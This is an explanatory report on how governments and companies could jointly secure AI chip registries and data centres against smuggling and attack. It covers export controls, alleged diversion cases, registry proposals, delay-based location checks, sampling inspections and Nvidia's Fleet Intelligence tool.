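# How governments and companies can jointly secure AI chip registries and data centres

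## What needs protecting, and why neither side can do it alone

An AI chip registry records which advanced AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Whoever keeps the registry updates it when chips change owners, move or are scrapped. A data centre is an industrial building that houses large amounts of computer hardware and the power, cooling, network and security systems it needs. Governments care about both because the most capable AI systems run on thousands of these chips, and because the United States has restricted exports of the chips to China since 2022. Companies, however, make the chips, hold most of the data about them and run the data centres. Governments and companies therefore share the job of securing registries and data centres, but they know different things, have different powers and want somewhat different outcomes.

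### From designer to user

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chip" to mean a high-end processor used in data centres for AI work. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. A server maker mounts several of them in one machine, called a server, with ordinary processors, memory and storage. A server is roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Operators stack servers in racks and join the racks with fast network links into a cluster. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) reports that an Nvidia server of that time held eight H100 chips and drew 10.2 kilowatts, so a typical new data centre of 20 megawatts could hold about 16,000 chips.

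The supply chain is short, and a few companies dominate its early stages. Nvidia designs most of the chips; when Sastry and colleagues wrote, it had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, then produces them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Nvidia sells the finished chips to server makers. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, these include Super Micro Computer and Foxconn, and Super Micro accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Server makers supply the machines, directly or through distributors, to large cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, to AI developers, and to neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centres. Most AI development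 runs on rented chips, so the final user often never sees the hardware.

The supply chain starts with a few firms and ends with a great many, so chips are fairly easy to count as they leave the foundry but harder to count two sales later. Ownership can split again inside a data centre. Pilz and Heim estimated that in about 40% of data centres, one company supplies the building, power, cooling and guards while others bring the machines, an arrangement known as colocation. If a cloud customer uses those machines, three companies have a stake in the same rack.

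The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American export controls that apply when chips cross a border. Exporters need its permission, called an export licence, to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. In March 2026 they did not need one for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but Commerce said on 17 November that it would restrict shipments to those countries too, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

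Diversion means moving a chip to an unauthorised place or user. The uneven licence rules made diversion hard to spot, because the paperwork for a lawful sale to a real data centre in Malaysia could look identical to the paperwork for a criminal sale whose hidden destination was China.

### Chips, records and buildings

Three things need protection, and the attackers are not always the same people.

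The first thing to protect is the chips. In recent prosecutions, the smugglers ordered chips rather than stealing them from warehouses. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A batch can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The people involved are brokers seeking a profit, buyers who cannot get the chips lawfully and sometimes, prosecutors say, employees of the seller. Not every attempt starts at a big firm's sales office. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial Intelligence Technology* concerns three people who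 allegedly approached a Californian hardware company for chips worth millions of dollars, to be sent to China through Thailand.

The records also need protecting. They include serial numbers, invoices, statements about who the end user is, inspection reports and, where one exists, the registry that brings them together. A smuggler wants to falsify them. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026) describes an alleged scheme that combined false paperwork with shipments through third countries. A foreign intelligence service wants the records to be accurate and wants to read them. A complete list of a country's AI chips would show a rival state where that country's computing power is, and would show a business competitor who buys what from whom. Sastry and colleagues count leaks of strategic and commercial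 information among the main risks of governing AI through its hardware. Someone might also want to destroy or lock the records, so that nobody can trace a missing chip until the records are restored.

Data centres attract the widest range of attackers. A spy may want the AI models stored inside, a saboteur may want to stop the machines, and an insider with a pass can help either of them. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on US data centres, cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as those by outsiders. It also describes protesters who threw homemade explosives at generators, state hackers who gained lasting access to the water and power networks that data centres need, the risk of tampered parts from opaque suppliers, and Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026. It is hard to know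 how common break-ins are because operators have no general duty to report them.

These are separate targets, but a weakness in one exposes the others. Smugglers can hide a diverted chip by forging its registry record, and a saboteur who steals a copy of the registry can learn where the chips are.

### Who knows what, and who can do what

Companies have the detailed information. The chip designer knows which server maker bought which chips. The server maker has serial numbers, purchase orders and a file on each customer. A cloud company sees who rents its machines and how heavily they use them, and the site operator controls the doors, the cameras and the staff list. Some warning signs of diversion show up only at this level. In its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security asks sellers to look out for such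 signs. A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, gives two examples: the buyer provides no installation address, or the data centre due to receive the chips cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for them. Officials in Washington will rarely notice either unless the seller tells them.

Each company mainly knows its own step, though. Nvidia has a customer file on the server maker, but it may not know the server maker's customer, and it almost certainly doesn't know that customer's customer.

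Governments have powers that companies lack. They can grant or refuse licences, compel testimony and bank records, search premises, arrest people and ask a foreign government to do the same. They can check job applicants against police and security files, and their intelligence services can watch buyers abroad. They also have armed forces. Some of these powers go unused. American Security Project points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, and that no single federal agency leads the response when someone attacks one.

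BIS, the agency that matters most for chips, is also small. Peters (2026), who heads its export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that its resources were "spread thin" and that violators exploit its limited numbers. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement* reports that the bureau had $235 million for fiscal 2026 and asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the request would raise the number of export control officers stationed abroad from 25 to more than 65. Even that many officers could not visit every warehouse in Southeast Asia, and they cover all controlled goods, not just AI chips.

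### A shipment that disappears

Suppose a Californian server maker sells 1,250 servers, each with eight chips, to a distributor in a country where exports don't need a licence. The distributor names a local neocloud as the end user and signs for the delivery. Four months later the warehouse is empty and the distributor has dissolved.

The server maker can produce 1,250 serial numbers, the statement about the end user and proof of delivery. It may notice that nobody has ever asked for support on these machines. It cannot search the warehouse, open the distributor's bank account or look inside a data centre in China. An intelligence service might be better able to find the data centre, because a building with enough power for the chips is difficult to hide. Ten thousand H100-class chips draw nearly 13 megawatts before cooling, based on Pilz and Heim's figure for one server. But most large data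 centres hold general-purpose machines, as Sastry and colleagues note, so a satellite picture is not enough to establish what is inside. If agents get hold of one of the servers, they need the manufacturer's records to tell which sale it came from.

Something similar has allegedly happened on a much larger scale. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that presented it as the end user. A freight company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth, more than twice the annual budget of BIS, went in a few weeks of spring 2025.

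Both the company and the government did check. Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer's storage sites, where the conspirators had allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas. One auditor was off site, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, and received photos and videos of the replicas instead, according to the indictment as reported by Scannell (2026) in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI chips*. The conspirators later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them.

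Most of this remains allegation. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October, that the Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty, and that a third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. If the account is right, though, it shows that a second inspection adds little when it looks at the same thing as the first, since the company and the government both looked at boxes with stickers on them. A check that combined the server maker's records with customs data, bank records or a signal from the chip itself would have been much harder to fool by tampering with stickers.

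### What cooperation means, and where interests part

In public-private cooperation, a public authority and one or more companies each contribute something the other lacks (data, access, intelligence or legal force) to a common security task. It differs from three similar arrangements. Under plain regulation, the state sets a duty and punishes breaches, as with the licence rule for China, which binds Nvidia without its consent. In procurement, the state is a customer and writes security terms into what it buys. FedRAMP, the US programme of security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use, works this way, so it does not cover a private power company's cloud contract. Under self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules.

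Real measures tend to mix self-regulation, cooperation and regulation. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of its chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. The requirement is self-regulation because a company is imposing it on its own customers, but it is also cooperation because the results are meant for BIS audits as well. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion, would turn part of it into regulation. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports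 that the bill had been cleared for inclusion in the annual defence package by 4 December, but it was not yet law.

The interests of governments and companies only partly coincide. No company wants a smuggling case, and Super Micro's shares fell more than 20% in early trading after three people tied to it were charged. But the seller still gets paid for a server that is later diverted. Nvidia disputes that this gives it any reason to ignore diversion. In *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions of dollars*, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis (2026) quote the company as saying that diversion is "a losing proposition across the board", since it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

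Nvidia's record on tracking makes the point look weaker. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Yet Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Foster adds that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Use of Fleet Intelligence became mandatory only in late November, when Congress was about to question Huang.

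Governments have mixed aims too. The Trump administration wants to sell more American AI chips abroad while keeping them out of China, and the same bureau handles both jobs. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes staff turnover of nearly 20%, a drop of about a quarter in licences processed, and export backlogs worth billions of dollars. An exporter that has waited months for a licence has some reason to question whether volunteering more information to the same office would help it.

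## What an AI chip registry records

An entry in an AI chip registry needs only a unique identifier, the chip's model, owner and location, the date of the latest change, and a status such as "in use", "under repair" or "destroyed". The registry also records the events that changed those fields: manufacture, sale, move, resale, repair and destruction. If a chip is missing from the warehouse where it is registered, an investigator can use this history to find out who sold it to the warehouse's tenant, and when.

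Everything else in a registry entry depends on the chip's identifier. A printed serial number is a weak identifier, as the use of a hair dryer in the Super Micro case suggests. Sastry and colleagues mention a physically unclonable function, which identifies a device by a physical fingerprint that is very hard to copy, but they leave open how to mark every chip cheaply without damaging it. For the chip's location, a country name is enough to show that it is supposed to be outside China, but an inspector needs a street address.

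An AI chip registry differs from several similar records. A data centre registry lists buildings, their operators and their capacity. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, came close to creating one by requiring companies to report where their large computing clusters were and how much computing power each had. Such a list does not identify individual chips, so nobody could use it to trace a chip that turned up elsewhere. An AI model registry lists trained AI systems and their developers, not hardware. A customs record describes a consignment on the day it crosses a border, and nobody updates it when the importer resells the goods. A live feed, such as the one from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, covers only machines that are running, but a chip registry also needs entries for spare chips in storage.

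### Where the idea came from

Researchers proposed chip registries in 2023 for two purposes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one, which is to let governments check each other's promises about how they train AI. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an owner's chips for traces of a forbidden training run. The sample is of little use unless it comes from a complete list, because an owner could use undeclared chips for the forbidden run. Shavit therefore proposed a "chip-owner directory" that all the governments involved would trust, with an international consortium monitoring the chip supply chain.

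*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, addressed a more immediate problem. BIS could not reliably tell where exported chips were supposed to be, so its officers had nothing to compare with what they found. The paper proposed that BIS collect this data as a condition of export licences that it would normally approve. Unlike Shavit's registry, one built for this purpose can omit chips that never leave the United States.

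Sastry and colleagues took up both proposals in 2024 and described an international ledger of transfers, which auditors could use to decide who was liable for a diverted chip. Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined a US version in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 election. It found that registering chips at manufacture would be much easier than tracking resales between foreign companies, because the government would need only two or three American vendors to take part. Nvidia and AMD alone had over 95% of the market. To track the resales, the government would have to extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, and Convergence Analysis expected allies to object.

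A registry lists chips because tracking buildings alone may not be enough, even though buildings are bigger and stay in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so no single building need look important. Secret data centres may also be hard to find, while new chips all come through a narrow supply chain.

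*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes giving each chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory and recording its owner, location and declared purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The treaty's rules are the most exact of the three, and it adds a field for the links between chips, because linked chips can work together on one large task.

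| Proposal | Chips covered | Smallest holding covered | Who keeps the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Data centre AI chips | Not fixed; individual buyers may be exempt | An international consortium |
| CNAS | Exported chips under US controls | Purchases of 8 or fewer may be exempt | BIS |
| Sastry and colleagues | New, cutting-edge AI chips | Left open | Left open |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | State-of-the-art AI chips | Not stated | The United States and its allies |
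| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips above a performance threshold | Not stated | A new international technical body |
| Scher and colleagues | All AI chips in a covered cluster | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A treaty agency that answers to the United States and China |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the draft treaty's threshold exempts nearly every private individual. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, including some with much higher thresholds. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would start licensing computing clusters at 10^17 operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre would start at 10^18. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so these thresholds equal roughly 100 and 1,000 chips.

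Koopmanschap and Barten find a registry of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals. They say the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, only tracks production, but it also describes a central registry that stores where chips are used. The researchers broadly agree that someone should keep a registry, but they disagree about how much it should record and who should be trusted with it.

### One chip from factory to scrap

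No registry yet works in the way described here; the steps combine what the proposals would require.

When a foundry in Taiwan finishes a silicon wafer, which holds dozens of chips, the foundry reports the output. Other firms then cut the wafer, package the chips and test them. Shavit notes that these later steps happen at more sites than fabrication does, so each firm must sign for what it receives. The designer, such as Nvidia, then registers each finished chip with its identifier and model, and appears as its first owner.

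Nvidia sells the chip to a server maker and reports the sale. The server maker confirms that the chip has arrived, mounts it in a server with seven others and links the eight identifiers to the server's serial number, because the chips will now usually move with the server. It then sells the server to a neocloud in Malaysia and reports the sale, and the neocloud confirms delivery and gives the address. The registry needs both reports because a seller reporting alone could name a buyer that does not exist. Under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, the treaty agency would also need 14 days' notice of the transfer and would have to approve it.

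The chip fails in its second year. The neocloud reports the failure, and Nvidia reports that it has received the chip and sent a replacement with a new identifier. The CNAS paper guesses that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year under heavy use. At that rate, a site with 16,000 chips would file about 800 failure reports a year, more than two a day. Careless repair records would probably cause many of the registry's false alarms.

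Nvidia repairs the chip and returns it, and two years later the neocloud sells its old servers to a smaller company. This resale is harder to record than the original sale, because the buyer may never have dealt with the maker or heard of the registry. Shavit and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would both make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. This gives the neocloud a good reason to register the buyer, since otherwise it remains responsible. The rule works badly when the last recorded holder is a shell company that has dissolved. The CNAS paper would let BIS investigate the chip's earlier owners too.

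Finally, the smaller company scraps the chip and reports the destruction, which a recycler or inspector confirms. The draft treaty treats a broken chip as a working one until officials have supervised and certified its destruction, and it forbids salvaging the parts without permission. Nobody searches for a chip marked "destroyed", so a false scrapping report would be very useful to a smuggler.

### Adding up the entries

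Suppose a maker ships 100,000 chips of one model in a year. Owners register 97,000 of them at declared sites, and the records show another 1,200 as failed or returned.

100,000 − 97,000 − 1,200 = 1,800

Somebody has to explain those 1,800 chips, which would fill 225 servers and be worth about $56 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s.

A gap between the number of chips shipped and the number registered may reflect late registration rather than smuggling. A maker that ships 100,000 chips a year ships about 1,900 a week, so a week's delay in registration would explain a gap of that size. Under the draft treaty, governments would update their registers only every 90 days, which allows far longer delays. The registry's staff would therefore check dispatch dates first. They would telephone about a chip that left the factory eight months ago and still has no registered owner,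 but not about one that left last week.

The true gap could also be larger than 1,800. If 500 chips appear twice because both the old and new owners list them after a resale, only 96,500 different chips are registered and 2,300 are missing. If the maker and the recyclers can confirm only 900 of the 1,200 failures and returns, the gap rises to 2,600. Matching entries by identifier would reveal both problems, which comparing totals would miss. Even if every entry matches, someone still has to check that the chips are where the owners say, because a match shows only that the records agree.

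If late paperwork explained 1,500 of the 1,800 chips, the other 300 would still be worth finding, because the hope in the CNAS paper was to hold smuggling into China to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

### Hard cases

Chips sold before the registry opens have no factory entry. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated where existing chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so governments could surely locate more. Of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners.

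A new registry would depend on owners to report their chips, because unreported chips are difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can usually identify a site with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, although they acknowledge that this figure rests on one study. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling.

Rented chips cause a different problem because the registry records who owns a chip, not who uses it. The entry for a chip in Johor does not change when a customer in Shanghai starts to use it over the internet. The United States has addressed this with a separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to obtain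 a US licence. A registry could add a field for the tenant, but tenants may change by the hour, so the registry would become a log of use.

Some important chip movements don't involve a sale. A cloud company might send 5,000 chips from its site in Virginia to its site in Singapore and still own them. A registry built from sales reports would miss this transfer, so the registry needs to record moves as a separate type of event. Some chips are never sold. Convergence Analysis notes that most chip designers other than Nvidia and AMD keep their chips and sell access to them through the cloud. The registry can include these chips only if their entries start at the factory.

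The largest gap in a registry is chips from makers outside the scheme. Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to build a secret factory for "ghost chips", their term for untraced chips close to the state of the art. A factory inside the scheme might under-report its output, but inspectors could compare its reports with its purchases of materials. If a Chinese factory operated openly but declined to report, an American registry would have no production total from which to subtract the chips it had recorded. This is tolerable for export control, since the United States is not trying to stop Chinese chips from reaching China, but a treaty to limit AI training would have to account for them.

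### Partial registries, and Malaysia's plan

Parts of a registry already exist. When CNAS published its paper in 2023, BIS required reports after shipment for certain high-performance computers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supplies locations for some chips, and the Chip Security Act would add more if Congress passes it. None of these tracks a chip from manufacture to disposal.

Malaysia wants its own record, and on 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should disclose their operators, locations and electricity use, and the number of GPUs they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes a law under consideration, while the Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the state news agency Bernama, reports that Malaysia will write the duty into law. The duty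 is not yet law. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to present its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The duty would cover only GPUs under US export controls.

The plan records less than the six fields of a full entry. It includes the location and the operator, who may not own the chips. Johari did not say whether operators must give models and serial numbers, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA. If they do not have to, officials could count chips but not identify individual ones. An import count also misses chips that leave. If a site imports 8,000 GPUs and a tenant secretly sends 2,000 abroad, the count is still 8,000. Electricity readings might raise suspicion, but Tom's Hardware thinks it practically impossible to work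 out the number of chips from power use alone.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a trade permit from anyone who exports US-made high-performance AI chips or moves them through the country, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). They must also give 30 days' notice for items not on the country's list of strategic goods. Smugglers are unlikely to give notice, but the rule does create a record of lawful departures, which officials could subtract from imports if both records used the same identifiers.

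On 12 November, Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, he said the government had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. It could not proceed without the shipping manifests. Both statements can be true if the re-exports were lawful or if nobody can prove them. If the government had serial numbers and import dates on file, officials could at least ask a data centre to show them the chips.

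Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects have begun operating, so many of the other 62 could register their chips from the first delivery.

### Benefits and objections

The main argument for a registry is that nobody can currently count the missing chips. Fist and Grunewald guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips into China that year. Their next estimate, announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024. The ranges are this wide because researchers have to combine public evidence with a probability model. A registry would give BIS a list of places to look and show prosecutors a chip's last known owner, though it would not catch smugglers by itself.

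Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The CNAS paper estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million, and a full registry with random inspections about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff. The second figure assumes 500 inspections a year, but the paper plans for 30,000, which at its price of $200 each would raise the total to about $17 million. That is still small compared with the sums alleged in the Super Micro case. The estimate leaves out the time that owners spend on reports. Shavit replies that most of the chips belong to data centre operators, which are well suited to tracking them. That argument is less convincing for small resellers, where chips tend to disappear, than for Microsoft.

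Sastry and colleagues consider the privacy risk that a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse a list of who owns computing power. They reply that governments already track people across borders and many payments (American businesses must report cash receipts above $10,000), and that a registry can exempt small buyers. The CNAS paper suggests a limit of eight chips for this exemption. Eight chips make a complete server, so a smuggler could buy one server at a time. CNAS would therefore keep the exemption only while such purchases remain a small part of the market.

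Companies worry more about commercial secrets. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told Malaysian reporters that most data centre operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that colocation firms may not know who uses the machines in their buildings. He wants the government to set up a secure, confidential way to report first, according to The Jakarta Post. A registry that leaves out tenants would avoid part of this conflict, but it would not show who uses rented chips.

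Supporters of a registry disagree about how much unregistered chips matter. Shavit accepted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold and that governments might never find some of them, but he expected these chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. Scher and colleagues think the danger depends on the absolute number of unregistered chips, not their share of the total, so their draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find and declare every existing cluster above the threshold. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, an unregistered cluster could train a system in 2029 that would have needed 27 times as much computing power in 2026.

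The disagreement matters less for export control, because smugglers' customers mostly want the newest chips, and a new registry could cover those from the factory onward. For a treaty against dangerous training, Scher and colleagues have the better argument, because one undeclared cluster of old chips might be enough to break it.

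## Checking that chips are where the records say

A registry entry that places a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, shows only that somebody reported it there. To confirm the report, a manufacturer or government can time the chip's reply to a signal, rely on a signed statement from the company that runs the chip, or send an inspector. Each check can miss a diverted chip, but they have different weaknesses, so a smuggler who evades one may still be caught by another. In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring a check of this kind for every advanced AI chip sent abroad.

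### Timing a chip's reply

In delay-based location verification, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known location) sends a message to a chip. The time the chip takes to answer sets a limit on how far away it can be. GPS is a poor alternative because, according to Transformer, its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

The server also has to verify which chip is responding. Modern AI chips can prove this with an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of the chip's identity or configuration. Each chip holds a secret number called a private key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

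Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore, across the strait from Johor. It picks a new random number, starts its clock and sends the number to the chip. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server stops its clock and checks the signature against the public key on file. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass the check by replaying an old reply.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 12 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,400 km there and back, so the chip is at most half that distance away:

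12 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

A circle of that radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but no part of mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not respond over fibre in under 26 ms, even if it signed the number instantly. A cautious checker might allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The limit would then be 1,800 km, which is still short of mainland China.

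A cheat can delay a chip's reply to a timed location check but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the delay only makes the chip seem farther away. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that smugglers could fool location checks with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. This is a good objection to systems that trust the internet address from which a device connects, but it is much weaker against timed replies, because sending a reply from a chip in Shenzhen through a proxy in Johor lengthens its path. Delay is a bigger problem for honest owners, since a congested network can make a chip that never left Johor fail the test. The sensible response to a slow reply is to repeat the test and, if the chip fails again, send an inspector.

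The required precision depends on how far the site is from China. A limit of 1,200 km is good enough in Johor but useless in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). To locate a chip that precisely from timing alone, the whole exchange would have to take no more than 0.8 ms. That would require a landmark server very close by and almost no delay from the network or signing.

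A quick reply proves only that the private key is nearby. It shows that the chip is nearby too only if the key has never left the chip. If someone managed to copy the key, a machine in Johor could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Manufacturers store keys in protected parts of the chip for this reason, but a state intelligence service with physical access to a chip and months to work on it might still extract the key. CSIS criticised the original bill for not explaining how anyone would verify a location once an attacker had broken that protection. The method also assumes that the landmark server is trustworthy and that the list matching keys to chips is correct.

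A smuggler can avoid these location checks by unplugging the chip. CSIS points out that it is hard to tell why a chip doesn't respond, because big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and some data centres have no outside connection. But the checks are worthless if owners never have to explain why a chip isn't responding, so owners need a deadline for reconnecting it or showing it to someone.

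Estimates suggest that timing checks would be cheap. Transformer cites figures from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that the update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million, and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips used servers rented from Google's cloud, so some landmarks may not need new hardware.

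### Taking a company's word

A company can also certify, every few months, that it can account for all its chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act from June, sets out who could do this. The certifying company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that does, or satisfy the Commerce Department that it is reliable. A US-based company must also certify that it or its subsidiaries keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. (The bill calls these statements "attestations", which has nothing to do with a chip's signature.)

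Certification suits a company like Microsoft running its own machines in its own building. Its staff need an inventory anyway, they notice when a server stops working, and the check needs no outside connection. The company also has a lot to lose from a false statement, since the bill would treat a violation as a breach of US export control law. A distributor that plans to dissolve in four months has much less to lose, which is a good reason to restrict who may certify.

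An honest company with a wrong count is a harder problem. Prosecutors say Super Micro's audit examined replica hardware. If the company had signed a certificate based on that audit, it would have believed the certificate was accurate, but the certificate would have been wrong.

### Opening the racks

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose a site should hold 16,000 chips and 2% of them, or 320, are missing. If an inspector picks one entry at random from the registry, there is a 98% chance that the chip is there. The chance that 150 randomly chosen chips are all there is much lower:

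0.98^150 ≈ 0.048

The inspector would therefore find at least one gap about 95% of the time. The same 150 checks would be almost as effective at a site with 100,000 chips, but much less effective if a smaller share of the chips were missing. If only 0.5% were missing, 150 checks would find a gap just 53% of the time, and the inspector would need about 600 to get back to 95%. Even after a clean result from 150 checks, nearly 320 chips could still be missing, worth about $10 million at the H100 price given earlier.

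The 150 chips in the sample need to come from about 150 different servers. Each server holds eight chips, so an inspector could count 152 by opening only 19 servers. But thieves tend to take whole servers, and if 2% of the servers are gone, an inspector who checks 19 will find a gap only 32% of the time.

The inspector must choose the sample from the registry and give the owner little warning. The bill would accept "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this does not guarantee random or short-notice visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner with a month's notice could bring the missing chips back or set up convincing decoys.

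An inspector could check the sample by switching the server on and having each chip sign a random number, rather than by reading labels. A replica that doesn't work could not sign, and a chip borrowed from another site would give the wrong identity. Some missing chips will still be away for repair, so the inspector would check the repair records before counting every chip at the site.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

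Nvidia already has software that could support such checks. In 2025 it introduced a free tool that shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the machines' health and verifies their integrity cryptographically (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia offers the tool as a managed service, so it presumably receives the readings too. The code is also open source, so customers can look for hidden functions before they install it.

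The decision of 30 November 2026 to require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool gave it a second purpose, supporting BIS audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers itself after delivery. Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board.

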